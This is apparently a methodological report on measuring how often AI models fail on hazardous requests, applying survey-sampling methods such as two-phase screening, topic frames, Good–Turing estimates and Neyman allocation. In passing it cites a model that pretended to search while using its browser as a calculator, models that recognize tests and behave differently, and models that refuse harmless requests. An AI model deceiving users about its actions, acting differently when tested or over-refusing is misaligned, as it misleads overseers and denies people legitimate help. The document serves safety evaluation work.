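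The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It put the rate at which the model used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search at 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

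Another advantage of simulated conversations is that models seldom recognize them as tests. A model that recognizes a test may refuse more readily than it would in use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.1 percent of simulated conversations, 5.4 percent of real ones, and at least 98.9 percent of the items in each group of conventional tests. Those conventional tests covered capability and behavior such as deception, so the figure for sets of harmful requests could differ.

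Simulated rates from different years, or even different months, may not be comparable because the simulation methods can change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, put that model's harassment rate at about 0.056 percent of turns, or 56 per 100,000. The July figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth as high. However, OpenAI had changed its methods substantially in between, and when it simulated both models with the newer methods, it forecast about the same level of violations on average.

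OpenAI's later publications rely more on hard prompts to test how models handle harmful requests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to look for misaligned behavior, but it reported no simulated rate for harmful requests. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also lists no traffic simulation among its harmful-request tests.

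### Finding a rare hazard in traffic

Estimating how often an obscure hazard comes up requires finding the relevant conversations. Reading a random sample is impractical if only one in 10,000 conversations concerns the hazard. Survey statisticians usually begin with screening, which means running a quick check on a large sample to find members of the rare group.

Two-phase sampling is useful when a cheap check makes mistakes and a reliable one is expensive. Kalton and Anderson describe a survey of neurological disorders in a rural US county. Interviewers took a questionnaire to people's homes, and a neurologist then examined the people whose answers suggested a disorder. For AI traffic, a classifier can replace the questionnaire by dividing all the conversations into a flagged and an unflagged group. Experts then label a random sample from each group. The estimated number of real cases in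 a group is their share of its sample multiplied by the group's size, and adding the two estimates gives the total.

Many surveys examine everyone the screen flags and nobody else. That saves money, but it assumes that the screen misses almost no one. Kalton and Anderson report two rules from the statistician W. Edwards Deming for when two phases are worthwhile:

- The expensive check should cost at least six times as much as the cheap one, and preferably 40 times as much or more.
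- The proportion of missed cases among those the screen clears should be less than a quarter of the rare group's share of the whole population.

A classifier should easily meet the cost rule. If it costs a tenth of a cent per conversation and an expert's label costs $10, the label costs 10,000 times as much. The rule about missed cases is much harder to satisfy, or even to check.

In an invented set of 10 million conversations, 1,000 concern the hazard. The screen catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

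| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern the hazard | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Do not | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| All conversations | 10,799 | 9,989,201 | 10,000,000 |

Only 7.4 percent of the flagged conversations are real cases, but that is enough to estimate the total from a random sample. If experts label 1,000 flagged conversations chosen at random, they should find about 74 real cases, which implies about 800 among all the flagged conversations. That estimate would typically be off by about 85 because of sampling error.

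The unflagged part has only one real case per 50,000 conversations, so experts who label 5,000 of them have a 90 percent chance of finding none. If they find none, the upper bound on the share of real cases is about 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent, which is about 6,000 of the nearly 10 million unflagged conversations. The evaluator would know of roughly 800 cases and be unable to rule out another 6,000. If those 6,000 existed, the screen would have caught only 12 percent of all real cases instead of 80 percent.

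Finding a single case among the labelled unflagged conversations would raise the estimated total from 800 to about 2,800, far above the true total of 1,000, because each of those conversations represents about 2,000 others. The method is right on average over many surveys, but any one survey would probably come out somewhat low and might come out far too high.

This screen passes Deming's rule. Real cases are 0.01 percent of all conversations, so the limit is 0.0025 percent, and the true share among the unflagged is 0.002 percent. But the evaluator doesn't know the true share, and the upper bound of 0.06 percent is 24 times the limit. Kalton and Anderson warn that even a small proportion of misses in a large unflagged group can be a sizeable part of the rare population.

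More labels help slowly. Lowering the upper bound from 6,000 missed cases to 1,000 would take about 30,000 labels with no case among them.

A looser screen is often a better use of the money. Kalton and Anderson cite a study of deafness in children in which the first test, done at home, used a lower threshold for significant hearing loss than the later laboratory test. Suppose a looser setting of the classifier catches 950 of the 1,000 cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It then flags about 90,000 conversations that the strict setting doesn't, and 150 of them are real cases. Experts who label 5,000 of these should find about eight real cases, compared with 0.1 in a sample of the same size from everything the strict setting left unflagged. But the remaining 9.9 million conversations are still nearly impossible to check by random sampling.

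The evaluator could also write conversations about the hazard, in both specialist and everyday vocabulary, and count how many the screen catches. This directly tests whether the classifier can recognize the subject. But the result depends on how well the evaluator can guess how real users ask, so a high catch rate on invented conversations does not put an upper bound on the misses in real ones.

Two-phase sampling can also supply requests for measuring the failure rate itself. In the illustration, a uniform sample of 200,000 conversations would contain about 20 on the hazard. If experts labelled everything the strict screen flagged, they would find about 800, and the evaluator could have a new model answer each one. At a failure rate of 20 percent, that would give about 160 failures to study instead of four. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future simulations, in which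 developers would oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. The sample would still omit the conversations that the screen missed, and a model might well fail more often on those, since a hazard that is hard for the screen to detect could also be hard for the model to recognize.

### Privacy limits

AI developers have the best data, but even they can use only some of it. Williams and colleagues analyzed ChatGPT conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through OpenAI's API. Someone planning harm has reason to prefer several of these, so the hazard could be more common in the excluded traffic than in the sample.

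Removing personal details can also distort the measurements. OpenAI suspected that its removal process had caused false alarms in one category of GPT-5.5's results, presenting made-up facts as true.

Two-phase sampling makes the privacy problem worse, because people usually have to read the conversations. In the illustration, the experts would read 5,000 unflagged conversations, almost all of them innocent, and would probably not find the hazard. A developer could have a stronger model do most of the labelling and reserve the experts for unclear cases. That exposes fewer conversations to human readers but makes the estimate depend more on the model's errors. At these frequencies, a model that wrongly labels one harmless conversation in 10,000 as a case would double the apparent number of cases.

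Outside evaluators rarely see this traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead. It is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users let researchers publish them in exchange for free access. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is surprisingly good for common kinds of violation. But a hazard that comes up once in 10,000 conversations would appear only about ten times in a sample this size, and people who agreed to publication seem unlikely to ask for help with something dangerous.

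### Why past traffic may not predict attackers

The forecasts stayed reasonably accurate when users' requests changed between one GPT-5 model and the next. Williams and colleagues caution that this doesn't show how accurate forecasts would be after a sudden jump in what a model can do. People don't usually ask a model for help they know it can't give, so past conversations may contain almost no requests for the most dangerous things a new model makes possible. News events and new tools can also change what people ask.

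Attackers create a further difficulty because they respond to the safeguard. A model's failure rate has little effect on what most users ask about. But an attacker who learns that a model fails on some obscure topic will ask about it more, and may tell others. The traffic share Wₕ then depends on the failure rate rₕ, so a share measured before the discovery is too low.

The simulation also replaces only the last answer in a conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments concerned ordinary traffic. An attacker can read each answer from the new model and change the next request in response, whereas the requests in a recorded conversation are fixed.

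Some failures are too rare for simulation to find reliably. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks and simulation for the range of problems likely to occur in everyday use.

An evaluator concerned with attackers should therefore treat traffic weights as assumptions to vary. If attackers raised the share of requests on obscure topics in the invented test from 1 to 10 percent, the traffic-weighted average would rise from 1.19 to 2.9 percent with no change in the model. The failure rate on obscure topics would stay at 20 percent, and publishing it separately would let others repeat the calculation with their own assumptions about attackers.

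## Listing hazard topics and dividing them into strata

No complete list of hazard topics exists, so an evaluator who wants a separate failure rate for obscure topics first has to build a list to sample from, called the frame.

### Building the list

The evaluator starts by deciding what counts as one topic. A workable rule is that two requests share a topic if they concern the same substance, device or procedure. Without a rule like this, two people working from the same documents could produce lists of 200 and 2,000 topics.

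Laws and company policies are obvious sources of hazard topics. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its test set on eight regulatory frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and on 16 policies from nine AI companies. These documents yielded 314 narrow categories, which fit into 45 broader ones. HarmBench has prompts in only 12 of the 45, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier test sets, has prompts in 32. Some of the 314 narrow categories are still too broad to be hazard topics. For example, one covers all medical and pharmaceutical advice.

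*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* reports that company policies together cover more categories of risk than government rules do, so a list drawn only from laws would have gaps. Laws provide better detail because their annexes name individual substances, and SoSBench took many of its terms from such documents. However, a new hazard may take years to appear in a regulation. Incident records add misuse that has already happened and been noticed.

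Experts can name hazards that appear in none of these sources. Kalton and Anderson mention snowballing, in which people already on the list suggest others, as a way to build a sampling frame for a rare population. An evaluator can ask each expert for topics and for the names of other experts. Consulting outside experts seems to be uncommon. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reported working on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

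Next, the evaluator merges synonyms, because one substance can have a technical name, several trade names and a slang name in each language. Kalton and Anderson warn that matching entries across lists is notoriously error-prone. A missed match gives a topic two entries and twice the chance of selection, while wrongly merging two topics removes one from the list, probably without anyone noticing. Software can suggest matches, but a specialist should approve them.

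Removing duplicates also takes judgment, because two entries can be worded differently but mean the same thing. One practitioner in the interview study had reused a dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions and found that most were rewordings of the same action.

The evaluator should keep a record for each topic. The table shows an invented one.

| What to record | Invented entry | Use |
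|---|---|---|
| Names | One technical name, two trade names, one slang name | Prevents four separate entries and supplies vocabulary for prompts |
| Origin | Two regulations and one expert | Shows how many chances of selection the topic had |
| Date added | March 2026 | Separates the original topics from later additions |
| Field and severity | Chemistry, high | Assigns the topic to a stratum |
| Prompts in existing test sets | 0 of 2,000 | Measures how obscure the topic is to testers |

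### Topics that appear on several lists

After merging the lists, the evaluator can sample from a single frame in which each topic appears once. But sometimes merging is impossible. For example, a company might agree to draw a random sample from its incident records but refuse to share the whole file. The evaluator then has to sample each list separately, which statisticians call a multiple-frame survey.

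A topic on three lists can be drawn from any of them. If the draws are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the topic's inclusion probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). At 10 percent per list, that is 27.1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a topic on one list. The weights are the inverses of these probabilities, about 3.7 and 10. Kalton and Anderson also give a simpler method, which is to count a topic each time it is drawn and weight each draw by 1 / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃).

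The table applies the simpler method to an invented set of 400 topics.

| | Topics on all three lists | Topics on one list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Expected draws | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Weight per draw | 3.33 | 10 | |
| Draws × weight | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 20% | 11% without weights, 15.5% with weights |

The unweighted figure is too low because half the draws are topics on all three lists, which make up only a quarter of the total. Real lists probably lead to the same error, since well-known dangers tend to appear on more of them. (These weights count every topic equally. An evaluator who wants a rate weighted by traffic or severity has to apply those weights as well.)

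Another solution is to put the lists in a fixed order and count a topic only on the first list that includes it. If the evaluator draws a topic from the third list that is also on the first or second, the evaluator discards that draw. Kalton and Anderson point out that this requires searching only the earlier lists, and only for the sampled topics.

All these methods depend on knowing which other lists a topic appears on. Lohr (2022), in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, writes that multiple-frame surveys assume there is enough information to account for overlap. Mecatti (2008), in *A single frame multiplicity estimator for multiple frame surveys*, proposes an estimator that needs less detail about which lists an item is on, so errors in that information affect the estimates less.

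In multiplicity sampling, researchers create the overlap on purpose. A health survey might ask each household about its members and their siblings. This finds more people with a rare illness per interview, but a person whose siblings live in several households has more chances of being selected and so needs a smaller weight.

Expert nomination works the same way. Suppose an evaluator interviews 20 experts chosen at random from a roster of 100. A topic that 50 people on the roster would name should come up about ten times, while a topic that only one would name has a 20 percent chance of coming up. If m people on the roster would name a topic, each nomination should have a weight of 5/m. To find m, the evaluator can send the nominated topics to the other 80 experts and ask which they would have named, which takes them much less time than an interview.

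### Choosing the strata

A good stratum contains topics on which the model is likely to fail at similar rates. It also helps if a few strata contain most of the failures. Kalton and Anderson consider cases where 5 percent of a population belongs to a rare group, but half the people in one small stratum do. Sampling that stratum more heavily can cut the variance of an estimated average for the rare group by 28 percent if the stratum contains half the group, and by 90 percent if it contains the whole group.

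Topics can be divided by field, severity and familiarity. Field is useful because failure rates differ so much between sciences, and severity is useful because the evaluator may want a rate weighted by harm. Familiarity can mean how often a topic appears in existing test sets or in ordinary text, and either count should include all the topic's names. A topic that is common in textbooks but absent from test sets deserves particular attention, because a model may know a lot about it but have had little safety training on it.

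Language and type of help are properties of a request, because users can ask about the same topic in English or Korean and can want background, a plan or help with something that went wrong. One practitioner in the interview study reported that a model answered a health question harshly and sarcastically in English, but dismissed the concern when asked the same question in Chinese.

Using all five variables at once produces too many strata. Six fields, three levels of severity, three levels of familiarity, four languages and four types of help make 864 combinations. A budget of 2,000 tests would allow about two for each, and two tests can only give an estimated failure rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent.

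Strata that are too coarse hide differences. Zeng and colleagues found that models mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many often complied when the target was a person's occupation or genetic information. A single figure for hate speech would average these together. A reasonable compromise is to define the strata by field, severity (two levels) and familiarity (two levels). That makes 24 strata with about 83 tests each, and the evaluator can spread languages and types of help evenly within each stratum.

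The evaluator should write down the strata before seeing any results. Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of requests in each of 40 topics, and the evaluator tests ten requests per topic. By chance, about 24 topics will show no failures. If the evaluator then groups the other 16 as "weak topics," that stratum will show a failure rate of about 12.5 percent and the rest will show zero, even though the model is equally reliable on all 40. Someone who wanted a better-looking result could also merge a topic with many failures into a large, safe stratum.

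Fixed categories can miss harms that nobody expected. One practitioner in the interview study chose 22 categories in advance, while another read real conversations and then sorted them into six types of risk. An evaluator can combine these approaches by finding new groupings in one set of conversations, then measuring the failure rate for each grouping with fresh tests.

### Turning a topic into test requests

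To turn a topic into a prompt, the evaluator has to choose a task and a wording, and each choice is a separate stage of sampling.

Suppose a stratum has 300 topics. The evaluator draws 30 at random, then draws two of four types of help for each topic and gets three wordings of each combination, for a total of 180 requests. Each combination of topic and type of help has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent chance of selection, so its weight is the inverse, 20. If only two types of help make sense for a topic, the evaluator uses both, so each combination has a 10 percent chance of selection and a weight of 10.

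An evaluator can't know the probability of selecting a given wording, because nobody can list all the ways to ask for something. The evaluator can only describe how the writers worked and limit the conclusions to requests written that way. Extra wordings also add less information than extra topics, because a model tends to respond similarly to requests on the same topic. AIR-Bench, for example, has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category. Zeng and colleagues collected five to ten base prompts per category and reworded each one twice, so the 18 are probably about six different prompts in three versions each.

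*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of AI applications, recommends that prompts come from varied sources and include tasks, questions and statements. It describes requests from real users as the most realistic, though privacy concerns often prevent their use.

Many evaluators therefore have a language model write the prompts. Zeng and colleagues drafted prompts with three models, and people typically edited each prompt two or three times. Editing can fix a bad prompt, but it won't add prompts the model never wrote. Models tend to repeat the same subjects when the prompt doesn't specify one. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write a story 20,000 times, and half of the stories had a lighthouse. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that each model family has its own most common topics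 and typical level of technical depth.

These habits can be partly corrected. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), an analysis of about 1.1 million poems by 16 models, concluded that models can write varied material but tend not to. Their poems came closest to human variety when the prompt was rare or unusual, and the study recommends asking for unique content to get more variety. For safety tests, this suggests taking the topic and task from the frame and leaving only the wording to the model. Using models from several families and having specialists write some of the prompts should also help.

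The evaluator should record who or what wrote each prompt. If a model fails on 20 percent of the specialists' prompts and 5 percent of the machine-written ones on the same topics, the machine-written prompts probably lack something that causes the failures. If a writing model refuses to draft a request or makes it milder, a person should write it instead, because dropping such requests would tend to remove the most dangerous topics from the test.

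### Adding harmless twins

Each hazardous request needs a harmless counterpart, so that a model that refuses everything isn't counted as safe. In a hypothetical test of 100 such pairs, one model refuses 98 hazardous requests and 95 harmless ones, and another refuses 90 hazardous requests and five harmless ones. The first model fails on 2 percent of hazardous requests and the second on 10 percent, but the first barely distinguishes hazardous requests from harmless ones and would be of little use to people with legitimate questions on these topics.

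AIR-Bench can't show this difference because its main measure is the share of risky requests that a model refuses, although Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal. Matched pairs are already used to train AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a training set with 512 extra examples of unsafe behavior, concentrated on types that agents rarely commit, each paired with a matching harmless example.

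The harmless twin should have the same topic, language and specialist vocabulary as the hazardous request, but ask for something the developer's policy clearly allows. If only the hazardous request used technical terms, a model could tell the two apart by vocabulary alone. For some topics almost any detailed answer is dangerous, so the closest acceptable twin may be a question about history, detection or emergency treatment.

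### Estimating what the list misses

Kalton and Anderson describe a 1960s study of deaf people in Washington in which the researchers faced a similar problem. They compiled the fullest list they could from schools, social agencies, organizations for the deaf and deaf informants. They also sampled one in 120 of the area's general population to check how complete the list was.

For hazard topics, the equivalent check uses a random sample of real hazardous requests, which a developer can get by screening traffic. Experts identify the topic of each request and check whether it is on the list. If 100 of 2,000 requests concern topics that aren't on the list, the list misses about 5 percent of hazardous requests. The evaluator can add those topics, but still needs to know what share of hazardous requests the longer list misses.

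The Good–Turing estimator uses a random sample of requests to estimate the share of all requests that concern topics not in the sample. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to I. J. Good's work with Alan Turing on breaking codes at Bletchley Park. If f₁ topics appear exactly once in n random requests, the estimated share is f₁/n. For example, if 60 topics appear exactly once in 2,000 random hazardous requests, the estimate is that about 3 percent of hazardous requests concern unseen topics.

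Of the 2,000 requests, 60 are on topics that appear in no other request. So if the evaluator had seen all the requests except one picked at random, that one would have had a 3 percent chance of being on a new topic. The next request should have about the same chance.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, analyze how far off this estimate can be. Its bias is at most 1/n, or 0.05 percentage points here. Its expected squared error is roughly (1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)], where f₂ is the number of topics that appear twice. If f₂ is 20, the estimate of 3 percent would typically be off by about half a percentage point. The typical error for a sample of this size would be about 1.8 points in the worst case.

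An evaluator who already has a list should count only the topics that the list lacked. If 45 of the 60 topics were already on it, 15 were new, and the expanded list still misses an estimated 15/2,000, or 0.75 percent, of hazardous requests.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes the share of unseen cases from the number of new species that more sampling will find and from the total number of species. Both numbers can be large even when the share is small. Anne Chao's 1984 lower bound on the total implies at least f₁²/(2f₂) unseen topics, which is 60²/40 = 90 in the illustration. If there were exactly 90, they would share 3 percent of requests, so each would come up about once in 3,000 requests on average.

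Chao's formula is close to exact when the rare topics are about equally common. If some are much rarer than others, the true number is higher than the formula gives, and no sample can rule out a vast number of extremely rare topics. The result is also sensitive to f₂. If only ten topics appeared twice, the bound would be 180. Since f₁ and f₂ vary by chance, the calculated bound can also exceed the true number.

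Eriksson recommends the Good–Toulmin estimator for predicting how many new topics further sampling would find, provided the new sample is no larger than the old one. The formula is rf₁ − r²f₂ + r³f₃ and so on, where r is the size of the new sample divided by the size of the old one and fₖ is the number of topics that appeared exactly k times. Suppose ten topics appear three times, six appear four times and four appear five times. Another 1,000 requests (r = 0.5) should then reveal about 26 new topics. This estimate can help an evaluator decide whether to keep looking.

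A topic that appears once or twice in a sample is barely better covered than one that never appears. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes measuring the share of cases in categories that appear fewer than τ times in a sample. When τ is 1, this is the share that Good–Turing estimates. When τ is 5, the same method divides the number of requests whose topic appears at most five times by the sample size. In the illustration, that is (60 + 40 + 30 + 24 + 20) / 2,000, so about 8.7 percent of requests concern topics with fewer than five examples.

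In their experiments, Pal and colleagues instead used each category's share of the sample as its probability. That gives unseen categories a probability of zero, so the result is always zero when τ is 1. Here it would be 7.7 percent when τ is 5. They tested the idea on data from wearable sensors and 275 hospital admissions, not on language models. In both datasets, about 95 percent of the data fell in categories with fewer than five examples, which they take as evidence of a general pattern. This match is weak evidence because the result depends on how finely the data is divided. Their estimates for one set of sensor data rose as they increased the number of categories from 14 to 44 and then to 78. An evaluator who reports blind-spot mass for hazard topics should therefore publish the rule for what counts as one topic.

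Evaluators also tend to check their estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks low enough, which makes them more likely to stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper bound that remains valid however often the evaluator checks. They imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(u − Z), where λ is the size of the bet and Z is 1 if the test shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. If the true chance is u or higher, the money doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. The upper bound is the highest u for which the money hasn't yet reached that amount.

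One test of this method used records of coding agents that contained 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that fewer than 10 percent of future sessions would show a new kind. The same calculation works for new hazard topics, but lowering the bound to 1 percent would take far more data.

### Why curated test sets give the wrong answer

All of these estimates require random draws from the requests the evaluator cares about. In a curated test set, the number of topics that appear once (f₁) depends on the rules for building the set. AIR-Bench has at least five base prompts in every category, so f₁ is zero and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing share would also be zero. In a list without duplicates, every topic appears once and the estimate is 100 percent. (*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that a related estimate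 of the total number of categories is undefined in that case.) Neither number is evidence about the hazards that are missing.

Li, Hays and colleagues show how to correct for a sample that differs from real use. Their method weights each new failure by P/Q, where P is the request's probability in real use and Q is its probability in the test. The evaluator must know this ratio, and it must have an upper limit. Hand-written test sets meet neither condition, because Q is unknown, and Q is zero for any topic the writers never thought of.

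Samples of real traffic have milder versions of these problems. If a classifier selected the requests, the 3 percent applies only to hazards that the classifier can detect. One user may also send 30 requests on the same obscure topic, which makes the topic look common and lowers f₁. Eriksson notes that butterflies tend to appear in clusters and suggests treating each day's catch as one observation. An evaluator could likewise count a topic once per user. Severity is a separate problem, because the unseen 3 percent could include the most dangerous topics.

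Outside evaluators without traffic data can estimate how many topics they have missed by comparing two independently compiled lists. If one panel of experts names 80 topics, another names 60, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. The panels have named 100 between them, so about 20 are missing. This assumes that a topic on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Experts who have read the same literature will usually name more of the same topics than this assumes, so the true number of missing topics is probably higher than 20.

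## Dividing a fixed test budget among strata

After sorting the hazard topics into strata, the evaluator decides how many prompts to run in each stratum. With a fixed budget, every extra prompt on an obscure topic means one fewer on a common topic. The best split depends on which failure rate the evaluator most wants to know.

### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the prompts equal to its share of the target population. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate that a fixed number of prompts can buy. For n prompts in total, the number in stratum h is

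nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WₕSₕ

Here Wₕ is the stratum's share of hazardous requests and Sₕ is the standard deviation of results across its requests. If each answer either counts as a refusal failure or doesn't, Sₕ = √(rₕ(1 − rₕ)), where rₕ is the failure rate. Sₕ is about 0.1 for a failure rate of 1 percent, 0.4 for 20 percent and 0.5, its maximum, for 50 percent. Neyman allocation therefore favors large strata and strata where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes helps.

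The table applies the three rules to an invented case with a budget of 2,000 prompts. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its error due to chance. For one stratum it is Sₕ/√nₕ, and for the overall rate it is √(Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ).

| Stratum | Share of hazardous requests | Assumed failure rate | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known dangers | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 1,547 | 500 |
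| Specialist topics | 7% | 5% | 140 | 263 | 500 |
| Obscure chemistry | 2% | 20% | 40 | 138 | 500 |
| Obscure physics | 1% | 10% | 20 | 52 | 500 |
| **Standard error, in points** | | | | | |
| Overall rate (1.75%) | | | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Obscure chemistry | | | 6.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Obscure physics | | | 6.7 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

(These standard errors assume that the evaluator chooses each request independently. Several wordings of the same request would make them larger.)

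Neyman allocation gives the best estimate of the overall rate, as it is designed to. Proportional allocation would need about 2,440 prompts to match it. Equal allocation is inefficient for this purpose, and proportional allocation could match it with about 980 prompts.

Equal allocation gives the most precise estimates for the obscure strata, followed by Neyman and then proportional allocation. Suppose a developer will add a classifier if the failure rate on obscure chemistry is above 10 percent. The true rate of 20 percent is 1.6 standard errors above that limit under proportional allocation, 2.9 under Neyman allocation and 5.6 under equal allocation, so only equal allocation would make it very clear that the rate is above the limit.

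The allocation that best estimates the overall failure rate assigns few tests to the rare strata, because errors in those strata hardly affect the overall estimate. Obscure chemistry makes up 2 percent of requests, so an error of 6.3 points in its estimated failure rate shifts the overall estimate by only 0.13 points.

This allocation depends on weighting strata by traffic. If the evaluator wants a severity-weighted average instead, each Wₕ in the formula becomes Wₕsₕ, where sₕ is the harm score for stratum h. If a failure in either obscure stratum does 50 times as much harm as any other failure, Neyman allocation assigns about 270 prompts to well-known dangers, 50 to specialist topics, 1,220 to obscure chemistry and 460 to obscure physics.

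When tests differ in cost, the best nₕ is proportional to WₕSₕ/√cₕ, where cₕ is the cost of one test in stratum h. A stratum whose tests cost nine times as much therefore gets a third of the prompts it would otherwise get, relative to the rest. This tends to shrink the samples for obscure topics further, because their answers are more likely to need an expert judge. With a budget of $2,000 and tests that cost $9 in the two obscure strata and $1 elsewhere, obscure chemistry would get about 39 prompts and obscure physics about 15.

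### When oversampling improves the average

Testing obscure topics more heavily could in principle greatly improve the overall estimate. Kalton and Anderson worked out when sampling some strata more heavily improves estimates of how common a rare trait is. Their results apply directly to failure rates, because a refusal failure is a rare trait of a request.

The table uses their example again, in which 5 percent of the population has the trait and one stratum contains a tenth of the population. It shows how much Neyman allocation helps as that stratum's share of the cases grows. The variance is the square of the standard error.

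| Share of all cases in the oversampled stratum | Rate within that stratum | Variance compared with proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.10 |

Oversampling some strata yields a large gain only when the rest of the population has no cases and so needs no sample. Kalton and Anderson conclude that the oversampled strata must have a high rate of cases and contain a substantial proportion of all cases.

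In the four-stratum illustration, the two obscure strata have high failure rates but contain only 29 percent of the failures. More than half of the failures are on well-known dangers, where the model rarely fails but gets most of its requests. Neyman allocation therefore lowers the variance by only 18 percent in this example. The main reason to oversample obscure topics is to learn about those topics, since doing so will usually improve the estimate of the average failure rate only slightly.

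Kalton and Anderson also caution that planners usually calculate the best sampling rates from old data, and that cases are often less concentrated by the time of the survey. The same could easily happen with AI models, because a developer who finds a stratum with a high failure rate will probably train the next model to refuse there. A tester who relied on the old failure rates would then allocate too many prompts to a problem that the developer has partly fixed. Small errors in the sampling rates, though, raise the variance only slightly above its minimum.

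### Minimum sizes and other compromises

The evaluator can choose an allocation between *Neyman allocation* and *equal allocation*. According to *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009), when a survey has to produce estimates for several groups as well as for the total population, the main issue is how much to oversample.

The simplest compromise is to set a minimum for each stratum and divide the remaining prompts using Neyman's formula. Another is power allocation, which divides the prompts in proportion to a power of each stratum's size, such as its square root. The table shows both methods for the same four strata.

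| Rule | Well-known | Specialist | Obscure chemistry | Obscure physics | Standard error, overall | Standard error, obscure chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 1,547 | 263 | 138 | 52 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Neyman, at least 200 each | 1,367 | 233 | 200 | 200 | 0.27 | 2.8 |
| Neyman, at least 300 each | 1,100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| Square root of size | 1,304 | 364 | 194 | 138 | 0.27 | 2.9 |

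A minimum of 300 tests per stratum gives the same precision for the overall rate as proportional allocation, and cuts the standard error for obscure chemistry from 6.3 points to 2.3. There seems to be little reason to prefer proportional allocation in this case. The square-root rule also does well and requires no guesses about failure rates.

Survey statisticians have found similarly favorable tradeoffs in real data. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* gives an example with Swiss cantons, where capping the relative error of each canton's estimate at 8 percent greatly reduced the largest error with little loss on the overall objective.

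An evaluator whose budget is not yet fixed can calculate the sample size from the precision needed. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) sets limits on the error for every stratum and for the total, then finds the smallest sample that meets them all. In the illustration, a standard error of at most 2 points in every stratum and 0.26 points overall would take about 2,300 prompts, 15 percent more than the current budget.

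That study sets its limits on the standard error as a fraction of the estimate. For failure rates, limits in percentage points work better, because relative limits would put most of the testing where the model fails least. A relative error of 10 percent takes 400 prompts if the failure rate is 20 percent and 9,900 if it is 1 percent.

The right minimum number of tests per stratum depends on how high a failure rate the evaluator is willing to miss. *FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing the weaknesses of language models, treats three tasks as the minimum for estimating the failure rate of a cluster of related tasks. But if the true rate were 10 percent, three tests would show no failures 73 percent of the time. The evaluator would need 29 tests to bring that chance below 5 percent. With 25 clusters, *FailureScope* also found equal allocation slightly better than allocation by cluster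 size once the budget reached 100 tasks.

### Pilot samples and their trap

Neyman's formula requires each stratum's standard deviation, which depends on the failure rate that the test is supposed to measure. Evaluators therefore usually run a pilot, a small first round of tests, to get rough estimates of the standard deviations. They then use these estimates in the formula to divide the rest of the budget.

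When failures are rare, a small pilot can miss them entirely. If a stratum's true failure rate is 10 percent, ten pilot prompts will produce no failures 35 percent of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns that stratum no further prompts.

Suppose the evaluator in the illustration runs ten pilot prompts per stratum and sees no failures on well-known dangers, none on specialist topics, two on obscure chemistry and one on obscure physics. These results are close to what we would expect from the true rates. Naively applying the formula would assign all 1,960 remaining prompts to the two obscure strata, which have 3 percent of the requests. The final estimate would put the failure rate on well-known dangers at zero, missing about half of all failures.

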